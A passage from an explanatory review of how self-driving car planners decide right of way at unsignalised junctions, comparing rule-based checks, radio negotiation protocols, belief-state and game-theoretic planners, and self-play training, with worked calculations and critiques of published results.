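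The handbook's rules also conflict. At a T-junction, the side road may be on the right of the through road, and the general rule of yielding to the right would then wrongly give priority to the car on the side road. Karimi and Duggirala handle this by writing a separate set of rules for each kind of junction, in which the special rule replaces the general one, but someone still has to notice every conflict. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because two explicit rules applied at once and the software ranked them badly.

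They tested the program in CARLA with 120 vehicles on the map. From watching the simulation, they judged that traffic flowed better than under the simulator's standard method, which lets one car through at a time. The paper gives no count of violations or wrong decisions. The program also relies on every car's turn signal being accurate.

The formulas can also cause a deadlock. If four cars arrive in the same time step from four directions, the formulas make each car stop until another enters. The program rounds arrival times, and coarser rounding makes such ties more common. If the first car to arrive doesn't go, perhaps because it has broken down, every later arrival must wait for it, even one whose path never comes near it.

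*A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) avoids the four-way standstill with its own priority rules. Cars going straight go before cars turning left, which go before cars turning right. If two cars rank equally, the one closer to the crossing point goes first. If they are also equally close, one of the two roads has priority.

The cars in this scheme communicate by radio, and the car with priority can give it to another car. The scheme surrounds the car with priority with a forbidden area, which no other car may enter, and a negotiation area, where another car may ask to go first. In the simulation, the car with priority granted half of these requests. Queues began to build at about 400 vehicles per lane per hour, compared with about 600 for a planner that worked out the best order for all the cars together.

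One of the margins is optimistic because it assumes both cars can brake at 6 m/s². When both are travelling at 10 metres per second, the formula keeps the second car 10 metres behind the first. If the second car could brake at only 2 m/s², the lowest rate in the same model, it would need nearly 27 metres. These priorities also aren't the law, so a human driver who arrived first, or came from the right, would have no reason to expect them.

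### Right of way is given, not taken

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a more general approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets minimum distances and responses to keep a car from causing an accident. Xing and colleagues quote its principle for junctions as "right-of-way is given, not taken". A car with priority may go ahead because others let it, but it must brake if someone clearly isn't going to yield.

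For the car without priority, the principle leads to a simple check: it must always be able to stop before the conflict zone. Suppose the car is moving at speed v and takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it is still accelerating, at a rate a, while it responds. After that it brakes at a rate b. The distance it needs is

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 29 metres to stop if it takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 11 metres before braking, reaching 12 metres per second, and another 18 metres while braking. If the planner recalculates this stopping distance many times a second and brakes as soon as the distance to the conflict zone falls to that value, the car will stop before entering the zone.

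The check doesn't determine when a waiting car should go. A car stopped 2 metres from the zone passes it, because d is 1.5 metres at a standstill. If the car sets off at a gentle 1.25 m/s², it fails the check after about a quarter of a second. From then on, its safety depends on clearing the zone before anyone else arrives, so it still needs a gap threshold.

All these distances depend on the numbers that an engineer puts in:

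| Assumption | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 1 s response, braking at 4 m/s² | 29 m |
| Response in 0.5 s | 20 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 23 m |
| Braking at 2 m/s², as on packed snow | 47 m |
| Approach at 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 47 m |

Critics can object that the numbers are either too lax or too cautious. A car that assumes dry-road grip on snow will slide into the intersection, but always assuming snow will make it slow down far too early on a dry road.

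A car with priority can use the same formula to judge whether another driver can still stop, but this can raise false alarms. The formula gives a driver creeping out of a side street at 2 metres per second a stopping distance of 5 metres. Many drivers creep closer than that to get a view and then stop, as the driver in Las Vegas did before the Zoox crash. A car that braked for each of them would be a nuisance to the traffic behind it.

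Xing and colleagues criticize RSS for limiting traffic flow. In their simulation, it produced an average delay of 20 seconds at only 200 vehicles per lane per hour, half the flow that their own scheme could carry. But they modelled RSS as letting one car into the junction at a time, on the grounds that nobody knows where the others are heading. With four approaches, 200 vehicles per lane per hour means one car every 4.5 seconds, which is about as fast as cars can cross one by one. The stopping check doesn't require cars to cross this way, because it applies only to vehicles whose paths conflict, and a turn signal often shows which ones those are. So I take the result as evidence against one-at-a-time crossing more than against RSS.

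There is also a reply to the criticism of RSS's numbers. RSS aims for a car that causes no crashes and responds properly to other people's mistakes, but it doesn't promise that the car will never be in a crash. Every planner has to make assumptions about other drivers, because a car that assumed they might do anything could never enter a junction. In RSS these assumptions are explicit numbers, so a regulator who thinks 4 m/s² is too generous can change it.

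### A barrier that comes and goes

So far, deciding whether to go and choosing a path have been separate steps. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) combines them. Its planner considers possible drives over the next 35 seconds and penalizes each one for going slower than intended, leaving the lane or cornering hard. It then picks the drive with the lowest penalty.

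The planner makes the car yield by adding a penalty for being in the conflict zone, shaped like a smooth hill on the road. The hill rises when another vehicle is about to use the zone and sinks when the zone is clear. The planner predicts when vehicles will use the zone by assuming that each one keeps its current speed. The same calculation makes the car slow down, stop and go, with no separate instruction to yield.

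The team simulated two junctions. At the first, the car had to turn left through a stream of traffic. It slowed from 10 metres per second to a standstill, waited for a large enough gap and drove on. At the second, it let three vehicles from the right go first, then crossed ahead of two others that were stopping for it.

However, the hill only adds a penalty to a plan, so the planner can still choose to drive through it. It would do so if waiting added 40 points and driving through added 30. The outcome depends on how an engineer weighted the hill against lost time, and the paper does not prove that its weights always make the car wait. The planner also replans only every 5 seconds, so a car moving at 10 metres per second can travel up to 50 metres before it reacts. With its braking limit of 0.9 m/s², the car then needs another 56 metres to stop.

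Costa and colleagues also raise the hill for vehicles that should yield to the car but haven't nearly stopped, which is a sensible precaution against drivers who run a stop sign. But a driver who rolls through slowly keeps the hill raised, so the car waits even though it has priority. Google's test car got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 for much the same reason.

### Agreeing the order by radio

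Cars that can communicate don't have to infer which one goes first. *AROW* (Automated Right-of-Way), by Shah, Tian and colleagues (2023), presents a protocol for all-way stops in which the cars settle the order among themselves.

1. A car within 10 metres of the stop sign announces itself by radio and listens for 2 seconds.
2. If other cars have done the same, the last to arrive becomes the arbitrator and tells the rest, and they confirm.
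3. The arbitrator gives each car a turn, in order of arrival and at random for ties, and they confirm again.
4. The cars cross in turn. Any that arrived during the negotiation wait for the next round.

Unlike Karimi and Duggirala's program, this method can't deadlock when four cars arrive together, because the arbitrator breaks the tie. Shah and colleagues simulated it with 4, 8 and 16 cars that repeatedly returned to the same junction. They counted false starts, in which two or three cars entered at once because the order was unclear. They also gave some cars a 10% or 25% chance of jumping the queue at each stage of the negotiation.

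| Cars | AROW, all obey | AROW, 10% disobey | AROW, 25% disobey | Ordinary all-way stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 2.2% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The protocol works well despite some disobedience. But after repeated failures, the obedient cars stop using it and cross in order of arrival, and false starts return. With 16 cars and the higher rate of disobedience, at least one car crossed out of turn in 68% of rounds.

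When everyone obeyed, junctions cleared about as quickly as under an ordinary all-way stop. But that measure starts when the first car enters, so it leaves out the negotiation beforehand, which can take up to 6 seconds. The cars start negotiating 10 metres out so that they can finish by the time they reach the line.

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) goes further by removing both stop signs and turn-taking. Cars approaching a junction transmit where they are going, how urgent the trip is and how important saving fuel is. A large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides which approach road goes first and assigns each road one of three roles: go, yield, or share the junction at reduced speed.

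A language model takes a second or two to answer, which is too long for a program that updates speeds every second. LIDSA therefore queries the model while cars are still up to 400 metres away and stores each answer for reuse in similar situations. In medium traffic, it needed only about 19 answers an hour from the model and reused stored answers for 99% of its decisions. An ordinary program then turns the cars' roles into speeds. If a yielding car is 60 metres from the line and the other car will be clear in 5.8 seconds, the program slows the yielding car to 60 ÷ 5.8, or about 10 metres per second, so that it arrives just as the junction clears.

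Average delay per vehicle, in seconds, fell well below that of the alternatives at low and medium demand:

| Demand | Fixed traffic lights | Reserved time slots | Speed advice without a language model | LIDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 15 | 24 | 11 |
| Medium | 204 | 87 | 73 | 22 |
| High | 360 | 287 | 264 | 262 |

The main result is that LIDSA cut delay by 89% compared with fixed lights at medium demand. I would discount it because, by the paper's calculation, those lights were working at 63% of capacity, and lights with that much spare capacity normally delay drivers by well under a minute. Perhaps cars waiting to turn left blocked the single lane, making the real capacity much lower. The comparison with 73 seconds is fairer, and LIDSA's delay is still much shorter. At high demand, its advantage almost disappears.

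The evidence on safety is thinner. Lakas and colleagues report delays, queues, fuel use and how fully each car's request was met, but they don't count collisions or near misses. Their formula for yielding cars includes a safety margin, but they set it to zero. If the language model doesn't answer within 30 seconds, every approach near the junction gets permission to go, which is the wrong default, although this never happened in the tests.

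The final safeguard is a separate program that slows a car to 2 metres per second if it is in the same small square of road as another car on a conflicting path. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to slow to that speed, even at the 4.5 m/s² that LIDSA's simulated cars can manage. The junction is only 12 metres across, so the program would act too late for fast cars, though it can protect those already moving slowly.

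### Cars without radios

AROW and LIDSA both assume that every car has a working radio, and both papers leave mixed traffic to future work. If half of all cars had one, two cars meeting at a junction could negotiate only a quarter of the time. If 90% did, all the cars in a group of four would have radios about two-thirds of the time.

AROW and LIDSA could both let a car cross into the path of one that doesn't communicate. Under AROW, a car that receives no radio messages for 2 seconds treats the intersection as empty and may cross, even if a human is approaching in an old car with no radio. The simulation didn't test this case, because even the cars that disobeyed the rules announced by radio that they had jumped the queue. Under LIDSA, a car that declares nothing would be missing from the list of approaching traffic unless roadside sensors detected it. The language model could then clear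 another car to cross at 50 km/h.

A connected car therefore still needs cameras and lidar to find vehicles that aren't transmitting, the ordinary law to decide who goes first, and a rule for how large a gap it needs before going. Radio can help when it works, by settling ties or revealing a car behind a parked van. But a planner has to treat the absence of radio messages as a lack of information. If it assumes the road is empty, it repeats the mistake of Uber's Volvo in Tempe, whose software treated the space behind a queue as empty.

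### What the proofs cover

Most of these methods have been tested but not proven. The stopping check in RSS is an exception, because its formula guarantees that the car will stop before the zone if it responds within the stated time, doesn't accelerate harder than assumed, can brake at the stated rate and starts braking when the check fails. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* cites work that recast RSS in a logic for proving programs correct in order to find the conditions under which an intersection is safe.

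The proof assumes that the car has correctly determined that it must yield and has detected the vehicle it must yield to. Gulzar's car would have failed at the turn even with RSS, because RSS wouldn't have made it stop for a vehicle it hadn't detected.

*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* also offers a proof for junctions where a central computer coordinates the cars. The computer ranks the cars by priority and plans for them one at a time, starting with the first car, which it plans for without considering the others. For the second car, it marks the places and times where the two cars could collide as a danger region. It then works backwards from the second car's exit to find every position and speed from which that car can reach the exit while obeying the traffic rules and staying out of the region. If the car's present position and speed are among them, a safe crossing exists.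 The third car must avoid the first two, and so on.

The traffic rules are written as logical formulas, so an engineer can change a speed limit or ban a turn and have the computer check again. This was tried on a simulated T-junction with three vehicles. The guarantee holds only if the vehicles move as the mathematical model predicts and each one stays inside the region the others are avoiding.

A car without a radio could in principle fit into this scheme. The computer would put it first in the order and mark out everywhere it might go. For a human driver who could turn either way, speed up or stop, that region might cover the whole junction for several seconds, and everyone else would have to wait. A smaller region would let more cars through, but the driver would be more likely to leave it. The paper describes this trade-off and leaves the size of the region to later work.

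## Can a car work out whether another driver will yield?

A planner that uses a gap threshold assumes that an approaching car will keep its speed. A human driver waiting at a junction who sees the car slow down will often conclude that its driver is letting her go. A planner can draw the same conclusion if it estimates the probability that the other driver intends to yield and updates that estimate after every sensor reading. In simulation, such planners often wait less than simpler ones, but partly because other drivers brake for them.

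### From a guess to a decision

The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, applied it to a car turning at a T-junction without lights. Four terms matter most:

- The state is everything that affects the outcome, including where each car is, how fast it is moving and what its driver intends. No sensor can measure the intention.
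- An observation is what the sensors report, such as another car's approximate position and speed.
- The belief is the probability of each possible state, given all the observations so far.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action, such as braking or accelerating, for every belief.

Suppose a self-driving car and another car approach an intersection with no signs, where 70% of drivers in the other car's position yield. The self-driving car therefore starts with a probability of 0.7 that the other driver will yield. Suppose also that at each sensor reading, a driver who means to yield has an 80% chance of slowing down, and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, each reading that shows the other car slowing multiplies the odds that it will yield by four. In the table, the penalty is 1 for waiting and 50 for going when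 the other driver doesn't yield.

| Readings that show slowing | Odds that the other driver will yield | Belief | Expected cost of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 15 |
| 1 | 9.3 to 1 | 0.90 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 37 to 1 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 149 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

Going becomes cheaper than waiting once the belief passes 0.98, so the car should wait for the third sign.

A full POMDP policy also takes into account what later readings may show. Suppose letting the other car go first takes 4 seconds, wrongly guessing that it will yield counts as a 200-second delay, and each further reading takes a quarter of a second. The best policy is then to go once readings of slowing outnumber readings of steady speed by four, and to give way once the steady readings lead by two. The average delay, counting wrong guesses this way, is 2.9 seconds, compared with 4 for giving way at once and 60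 for going at once.

These calculations assume that the readings are independent, which they seldom are. A driver who briefly lifts off the accelerator will show up as slowing in several readings in a row. If all three readings come from one lift, the estimated probability that the driver will yield should still be 0.90, and a car that goes will be wrong one time in ten. Drivers also slow down for reasons other than yielding. In the Aachen recordings, they slowed before the zebra crossing even when nobody was there.

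### When both cars wait

Suppose both cars run this software and use the simple 0.98 threshold. Each slows down while it gathers evidence, and each counts the other's slowing as a sign of yielding. If both stop after two signs, each puts the probability that the other is yielding at 0.97, just below the threshold. A stationary car looks the same whether it is yielding or waiting for evidence, so further readings change nothing and neither car goes. If they had taken a little longer to stop, both would have counted a third sign and set off together.

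The law can break this tie if the car's initial estimate of how likely the other driver is to yield depends on who has priority. Suppose 95% of drivers yield when the self-driving car has priority. One sign of slowing then raises the estimate to 0.99, and the car goes. If the other driver has priority and only 10% of such drivers give it up, the car needs five signs of slowing before it goes. This is close to the Californian instruction that a driver may go first if they reasonably believe the other driver has given up the right of way.

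### What belief planners achieved in tests

Bouton and colleagues' car started from a standstill and chose one of four accelerations every quarter of a second. They compared it with a fixed rule that sent the car when no vehicle would arrive within 4.5 seconds, a threshold they picked because it produced no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. These are the results for left turns:

| | Fixed threshold | POMDP planner |
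|---|---|---|
| Average time to cross | 10.8 s | 10.4 s |
| Time other traffic spent braking | 0.19 s | 0.38 s |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 0.2% |
| Runs completed | 100% | 99.0% |

Two collisions in 1,000 runs could be chance. On right turns, neither method had any collisions, and the POMDP planner saved up to 6 seconds in heavier traffic. But with the planner, other drivers braked for twice as long as with the threshold method on left turns and three times as long on right turns.

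This happens because the planner's scoring penalises collisions and delay but not making someone else brake. It deducts 2,000 points for a collision and about 5 for each quarter-second decision, so the planner will accept roughly a 1% risk of a collision to save one second. Bouton and colleagues describe these settings as conservative.

Hubmann's 2019 thesis, *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, builds on his 2018 papers and describes a planner that accounts for uncertainty about where other cars are heading. In one simulated test, a car had to turn left onto a main road while a vehicle that might go straight on or turn off approached from the left. A planner that needed a single plan to cover both possibilities slowed down too much and missed its gap. Hubmann's planner slowed only slightly, because it could predict that later readings would show which way the vehicle was going.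 The readings showed this three seconds later, and the car merged nearly as early as one that was given the vehicle's route from the start.

Hubmann's model also assumes that other drivers will brake at 1.5 m/s² if the self-driving car would reach the conflict zone between 1 and 5 seconds before them. The German rule-checking program counts braking of 1 m/s² close behind another car as evidence that the car in front has failed to yield, so a plan that relies on other drivers braking may break the right-of-way rule.

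Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, tested Hubmann's method on traffic recorded from the air, replacing a car that had to yield with a simulated one. The recorded cars couldn't react to the simulated car, which suits a test of whether it yields. At a roundabout, the planner avoided crashes under most settings but often crashed when it sampled 500 or fewer possible futures per decision instead of the usual 3,000.

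The second site was a three-way junction where the approaching car always turned off before the paths met. Some of the settings that had caused crashes at the roundabout scored best there, because they made the planner ignore a car that never crossed its path. A developer who tuned the planner on that junction alone would choose the wrong settings.

*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) describes a program that advises a human driver to stop, yield or go. To account for right of way, the program's model of the intersection includes each vehicle's place in the order of arrival. In 60 simulated crossings, about a third of which had extra ties in arrival order and drivers who ignored stop signs, a program with fixed priority rules avoided a collision 61.7% of the time. Three methods based on partially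 observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) did so 93.3% to 98.9% of the time. The fixed rules failed most often when cars arrived together or the sensors missed something.

The gain is large, but the fixed rules were a weak baseline, since few developers would accept a planner that crashes in more than a third of its runs. The POMDP methods also chose the correct action only 74% to 78% of the time, so they often gave the driver wrong advice that by luck did no harm.

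### The cost of computing

The number of possible futures grows with every step a planner looks ahead. A car that chooses among four accelerations at each of 15 steps has about a billion possible sequences, before counting what other drivers might do. Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner ran in real time on a laptop when it made one decision a second. At four decisions a second, it took three times as long as the drive.

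Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) largely overcame this obstacle in *Vec-QMDP* by simulating many possible futures in parallel on an ordinary processor. Their planner explores them 227 to 1,073 times faster than an earlier one and can respond to a dangerous situation within 14 milliseconds.

The speed depends on two simplifications. The planner assumes that all uncertainty will end after its first move, and it simulates the other cars as following fixed paths whatever the self-driving car does. In the example above, a planner with the first assumption would wait for a fifth sign of slowing, because it always assumes the next reading will remove all uncertainty. It would also have no reason to creep forward and see how the other driver reacts.

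Faster computing doesn't help if the car updates its belief about the other driver too late. *DriveMind*, the system with the best give-way score on Bench2Drive, represents its belief as weighted written hypotheses. Its failures came mainly from updating the weights too slowly or from weak visual evidence.

### A game with two solutions

The belief in these examples is about what the other driver will do, but that driver is also trying to predict the self-driving car. Game theory models both sides' decisions. In the game below, each car either goes or waits, and each pair of figures gives the seconds lost by the self-driving car and then by the other car.

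| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car goes | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| Self-driving car waits | −2, 0 | −5, −5 |

This is a game of chicken, the same type that Soni and Fox used for pedestrians. It has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice and neither would gain by changing their own choice alone. Either the self-driving car goes and the other driver waits, or the reverse. The payoffs can't determine which will happen, but a priority rule can if both drivers know it and expect each other to follow it.

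There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random whether to go. With these payoffs, each would go about 5% of the time, so both would wait in about nine rounds out of ten.

Level-k models assume that drivers reason only a few steps ahead. In a simple version, a level-0 driver ignores everyone else and goes. A level-1 driver assumes others are level 0, so it waits. A level-2 driver assumes others are level 1, so it goes. Two level-1 drivers would get stuck, and two level-2 drivers would collide unless one of them reacted in time. A planner can assign probabilities to the other driver's possible levels and update them as before. With the payoffs in the table, it should go only if the probability that the other driver will wait is above 95%.

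*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports high success rates at simulated junctions for planners that combine game theory with search. But Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, criticize game-theoretic planners because human drivers are often inconsistent and don't choose the best option, and because the planners need a lot of computation. If each car picks one of four accelerations at five moments, it has 1,024 possible plans, so two cars have about a million combinations and four have about a trillion.

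### How generous is the other driver?

The payoffs in the crossing game assume that drivers care only about their own time, but some people willingly lose a few seconds to let someone in. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses this as an angle φ:

value to the driver = cos φ × own benefit + sin φ × other person's benefit

A driver's concern for others can be expressed as an angle. At 0° she cares only about herself, at 45° about herself and the other person equally, and at 90° only about the other person. If letting a car in delays her by 2 seconds and saves its occupants 6, she will do it if her angle is above about 18°. A planner that could estimate her angle from her driving could therefore predict whether she will yield.

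Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate the angle during a lane change by comparing how far the two cars have just moved. They combine this angle with the distance between the cars and their relative speed and acceleration to estimate the probability that the driver behind will yield. In simulated lane changes, their planner was safer and more efficient than the methods they compared it with.

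However, this estimate can make a driver look generous when she is only moving slowly. If a driver stuck behind a truck covers 5 metres while the self-driving car beside her covers 15, the formula gives her an angle of 72°, which would make her close to selfless, though she may have no intention of letting anyone in.

*SocialTraj* (2025) updates its estimate of each driver's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, throughout an encounter. In a merge recorded on a Californian freeway, the estimates for both drivers began near 0°, and the estimate for the driver who made room rose to about 135°. Taken literally, an angle above 90° means that she counted her own loss as a benefit. Psychologists treat social value orientation as a stable trait, so such a large change in a single merge probably reflects her decision to make room more than her character. The estimate helps a planner only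 if it rises before she makes room.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the use of a single angle to describe how much a driver cares about herself and others, a practice it traces to Schwarting and colleagues (2019), among others. A selfish driver cares a lot about herself and little about other people, while a reckless one cares little about either, yet both can have the same angle. The difference matters at a junction because a selfish driver will brake to save herself and a reckless one may not.

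### Moving in order to find out

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes an intersection planner that inferred drivers' intentions only by watching them. The survey notes that such a method does badly when the car needs to reduce its uncertainty before acting.

A car can reduce its uncertainty about whether another driver will yield by provoking a reaction. Suppose two stationary cars are deadlocked, each estimating a 0.97 probability that the other will yield, and one creeps forward half a metre. If a yielding driver stays put 90% of the time and one who intends to go does so 30% of the time, then seeing the other car stay put raises the first car's estimate to 0.99, and the deadlock ends. Google's car also inched forward at four-way stops, but to show other drivers that it was taking its turn. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering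 with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) proposes that cars identify when a driver's intentions are ambiguous and probe to clarify them.

Mustafa and colleagues' planner does this without a separate instruction to probe. It generates many candidate plans for the self-driving car, and a model trained on recorded traffic predicts several ways the surrounding cars might respond to each. The planner favours plans with good average outcomes. A plan that makes other drivers' responses clearer tends to score well, because the car can then adapt to them.

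In simulation, a planner that probes how other drivers will react was safer and more efficient than both planners that predict other drivers' behavior first and plan afterwards, and planners that allow for reactions but don't probe.

Mustafa and colleagues warn that a planner that predicts how other drivers will react to its moves may predict that everyone will make way. This can happen because most drivers who pulled out in recorded traffic had some reason to think others would let them in. A model trained on those recordings learns that other drivers brake when a car pulls out, and it may then predict braking even when there is no such reason to expect it.

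Their planner addresses this by sampling several possible responses and estimating the risk of a collision from them. This works only if the sample includes the dangerous responses. If one driver in 20 would not brake and the planner samples eight responses, the sample will include no failure to brake about two-thirds of the time.

### Why merging is harder than crossing

At a crossing, the conflict zone stays in one place, so a car can stop before it, and the encounter ends when one car has left. A merging car has to match the speed of moving traffic, choose where to join it, and then keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. In a dense queue there may be nowhere to join. For example, if cars are moving at 5 metres per second and 2 metres apart, nobody can merge until someone makes room.

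In *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, Zhao, Li and colleagues treat a lane change as a transfer of right of way. The driver behind in the target lane has the right to the space ahead of her. They divide that space into a forbidden area and a negotiable area, as Xing and colleagues did at junctions. The car changing lanes may enter the negotiable area if she agrees, because its presence there would only delay her.

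A car can avoid negotiating by merging only when nobody else has to adjust, which Zhao and colleagues say Mobileye's RSS requires. Suppose a lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, arriving at random. If a car needs a 3-second gap to merge without affecting anyone, 29% of gaps are long enough. If the driver behind agrees to give up one second, 43% are. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, lane changes succeeded noticeably more often with negotiation than with RSS. However, their main strategy assumes that every driver knows its principles and is willing to cooperate, and human drivers don't know them.

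Hubmann's merging planner treats each driver's willingness to yield as part of the hidden state and doesn't need an explicit agreement. The car approaches a gap to see how the driver behind it responds. In a simulation with four cars in the next lane and no gap large enough, the car first drew level with a gap, but the driver behind it didn't brake. The estimated probability that this driver would yield fell, so the car slowed down and tried the next gap back. The driver behind that gap braked about 10 seconds into the run, and the car changed lanes a second later. This respects the right of way reasonably well, because the car entered only after a driver had made room.

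Hubmann trained a classifier on real lane changes to predict which drivers will yield, and it was right 84.3% of the time. About 74% of the training examples were drivers who yielded, so a program that always answered "yes" would probably have scored about 74%. Wang and colleagues cite a neural network that was right more than 99% of the time, but it also used data the cars sent by radio. Hubmann's classifier is not accurate enough for a car to pull out on its prediction alone when the threshold is 0.98, but it can help the car decide which gap to try first.

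Zhang, Han and Grammatico modeled merging as a game in which the cars choose gaps, and tested their planner in dense simulated traffic in CARLA.

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car on a ramp that speeds up to test the drivers on the main road and classifies them by their responses. In one simulation, the car then merged ahead of a cautious driver but not ahead of an aggressive one. That was probably the safer choice, but the cautious driver lost time because of her caution, even though she had priority.

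### Unfamiliar drivers and pushy cars

A planner that infers intentions relies on a model of how people drive, but people drive differently from place to place. Suppose an engineer fits the example above to a city where a yielding driver is four times as likely to be slowing as one who won't yield, and the car then moves to a city where the ratio is only two. After three signs of slowing, the planner calculates a 0.99 probability that the driver will yield, but the correct figure is 0.95. The car will be wrong about 5% of the time when it goes, more than seven times as often as the planner predicts. This error would be hard to notice in a simulator whose drivers come from the same model. A fixed gap threshold is less vulnerable because it depends mainly on distances and speeds that the car can measure.

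The other risk arises when the model is accurate. In the crossing game, a self-driving car that visibly commits to going leaves the other driver with a choice between losing 2 seconds and losing 100. Any sensible driver will brake, including one with priority. A planner that predicts this and minimizes only its own delay will learn to push in, which worked for the car that never yielded in Broaddus and colleagues' experiment.

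Engineers can prevent this by limiting how the planner uses its belief about the other driver. The planner could use it only to check that a driver who must yield is doing so, or that a driver with priority has given it up. Otherwise, the car would need an ordinary safe gap, even if the planner was certain that the other driver would brake. Penalizing the planner for making a driver with priority slow down would also work. In the crossing game, pushing in saves the self-driving car 2 seconds, so any penalty worth more than 2 seconds removes the incentive to do so.

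## Do driving systems that learn from data or practice pick up right of way?

Learned driving systems pick up collision avoidance much more readily than right of way. Most training set-ups barely penalize a car for taking another driver's turn if it doesn't hit anyone, so they do little to teach it whose turn it was.

### Three ways to learn

A system that learns by imitation is trained to predict what a recorded driver did next. Recordings contain plenty of yielding, but they don't show why a driver waited. If the network's input leaves out the yield sign, it can only learn that cars sometimes stop at junctions. This probably explains much of one planner's large improvement on Smirnova and colleagues' traffic-sign tests after it received the signs as input and trained on drives that obeyed them.

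Recordings also contain few examples of drivers recovering from dangerous positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a camera-based driving system that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation drifts off the road, while the one trained in simulation slows and steers back. Recordings probably have a similar gap at junctions, because competent drivers rarely stop halfway across an oncoming lane. A system that imitates them therefore has few examples of what to do if it stops there.

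Some researchers infer the motives behind people's driving instead of copying the driving directly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, treat an unsignalised junction as a game between drivers and estimate from recordings how each driver weighs competing aims. This captures differences in driving style, but a pushy style does not give a driver the legal right to go first.

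In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy drives in a simulator, gains or loses points, and adjusts to gain more. It learns about priority only if priority affects its points, which depends on the scoring rules and on how the other drivers behave. If the other cars replay recorded drives and never brake for the policy, pulling out in front of one causes a crash, and the policy learns to wait. If they always brake, it learns that it can pull out without losing points.

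Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other cars run the same policy as the car being trained, so they improve along with it. It needs no recordings of human driving, and a car can practise for the equivalent of centuries. The training goals usually don't include right of way. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for example, uses the goals of staying on the road, avoiding collisions and reaching a target.

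### Practice at a single junction

In the late 2010s, researchers trained networks to cross one kind of simulated junction at a time, such as a side road with a stop sign or a corner with a blocked view. The reward typically added points for crossing and subtracted them for collisions and delay. This is a reasonable way to learn gap acceptance, because the car learns by trial and error which gaps are long enough.

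A recent successor, *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes a car that trains at many T-junctions and four-way crossings in the CARLA simulator. The other cars vary in size, speed and position in their lanes. The rule-based program that drives CARLA's own traffic has access to every vehicle's exact state and suggests actions to the car during training. The car is then tested without this help at three junctions it has never seen.

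The law in California, Germany and most other places sets explicit right-of-way rules for unsignalised intersections. The paper instead describes these intersections as lacking such rules and requiring implicit negotiation, which is a common view among engineers. This mistake affects what a system learns, because developers who believe there is no rule have no reason to reward following it.

### The Tartu experiment

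In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia published the most direct test of whether right of way emerges from self-play. They want to run a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, including residential streets where drivers yield to the right. They added parked vehicles, and pedestrians who crossed the road along fixed paths. Each training episode put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a 200-metre square for 20 to 40 seconds.

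The policy earned points for reaching waypoints, staying near the middle of its lane, pointing the right way and keeping moving. It lost points for crossing a red light and for hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road, with larger penalties for hitting them at higher speeds. It also lost a little whenever it accelerated, braked or cornered at more than 3 m/s². Most of these rewards varied at random from car to car, which produced both careful and reckless drivers.

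The reward did not cover yielding. The map stores yield signs and stop signs as the same kind of line, and most of these lines in Tartu mark yield signs, so the team didn't want cars to stop at every one. The team also had no reliable way to detect whether a car had yielded.

Under this reward, when a car fails to yield, most of the loss of reward falls on the driver who has to brake. In the earlier example, a car pulls out when a priority car is 42 metres away. The priority car can leave a one-second gap by braking at 2.24 m/s², which is too gentle to incur the penalty for harsh braking. It arrives a little later, while the car that pulled out loses no reward.

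The team then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. If both had kept their speed, they would have collided. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters and the side-road car in only 41%. A set of 63 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the policy may have had no preference for either road.

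When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the order in which the cars went changed in only one of the 63 encounters. In that encounter, the side-road car went first when the line was visible and gave way when it was hidden. The policy therefore seems not to use the lines to determine which car goes first.

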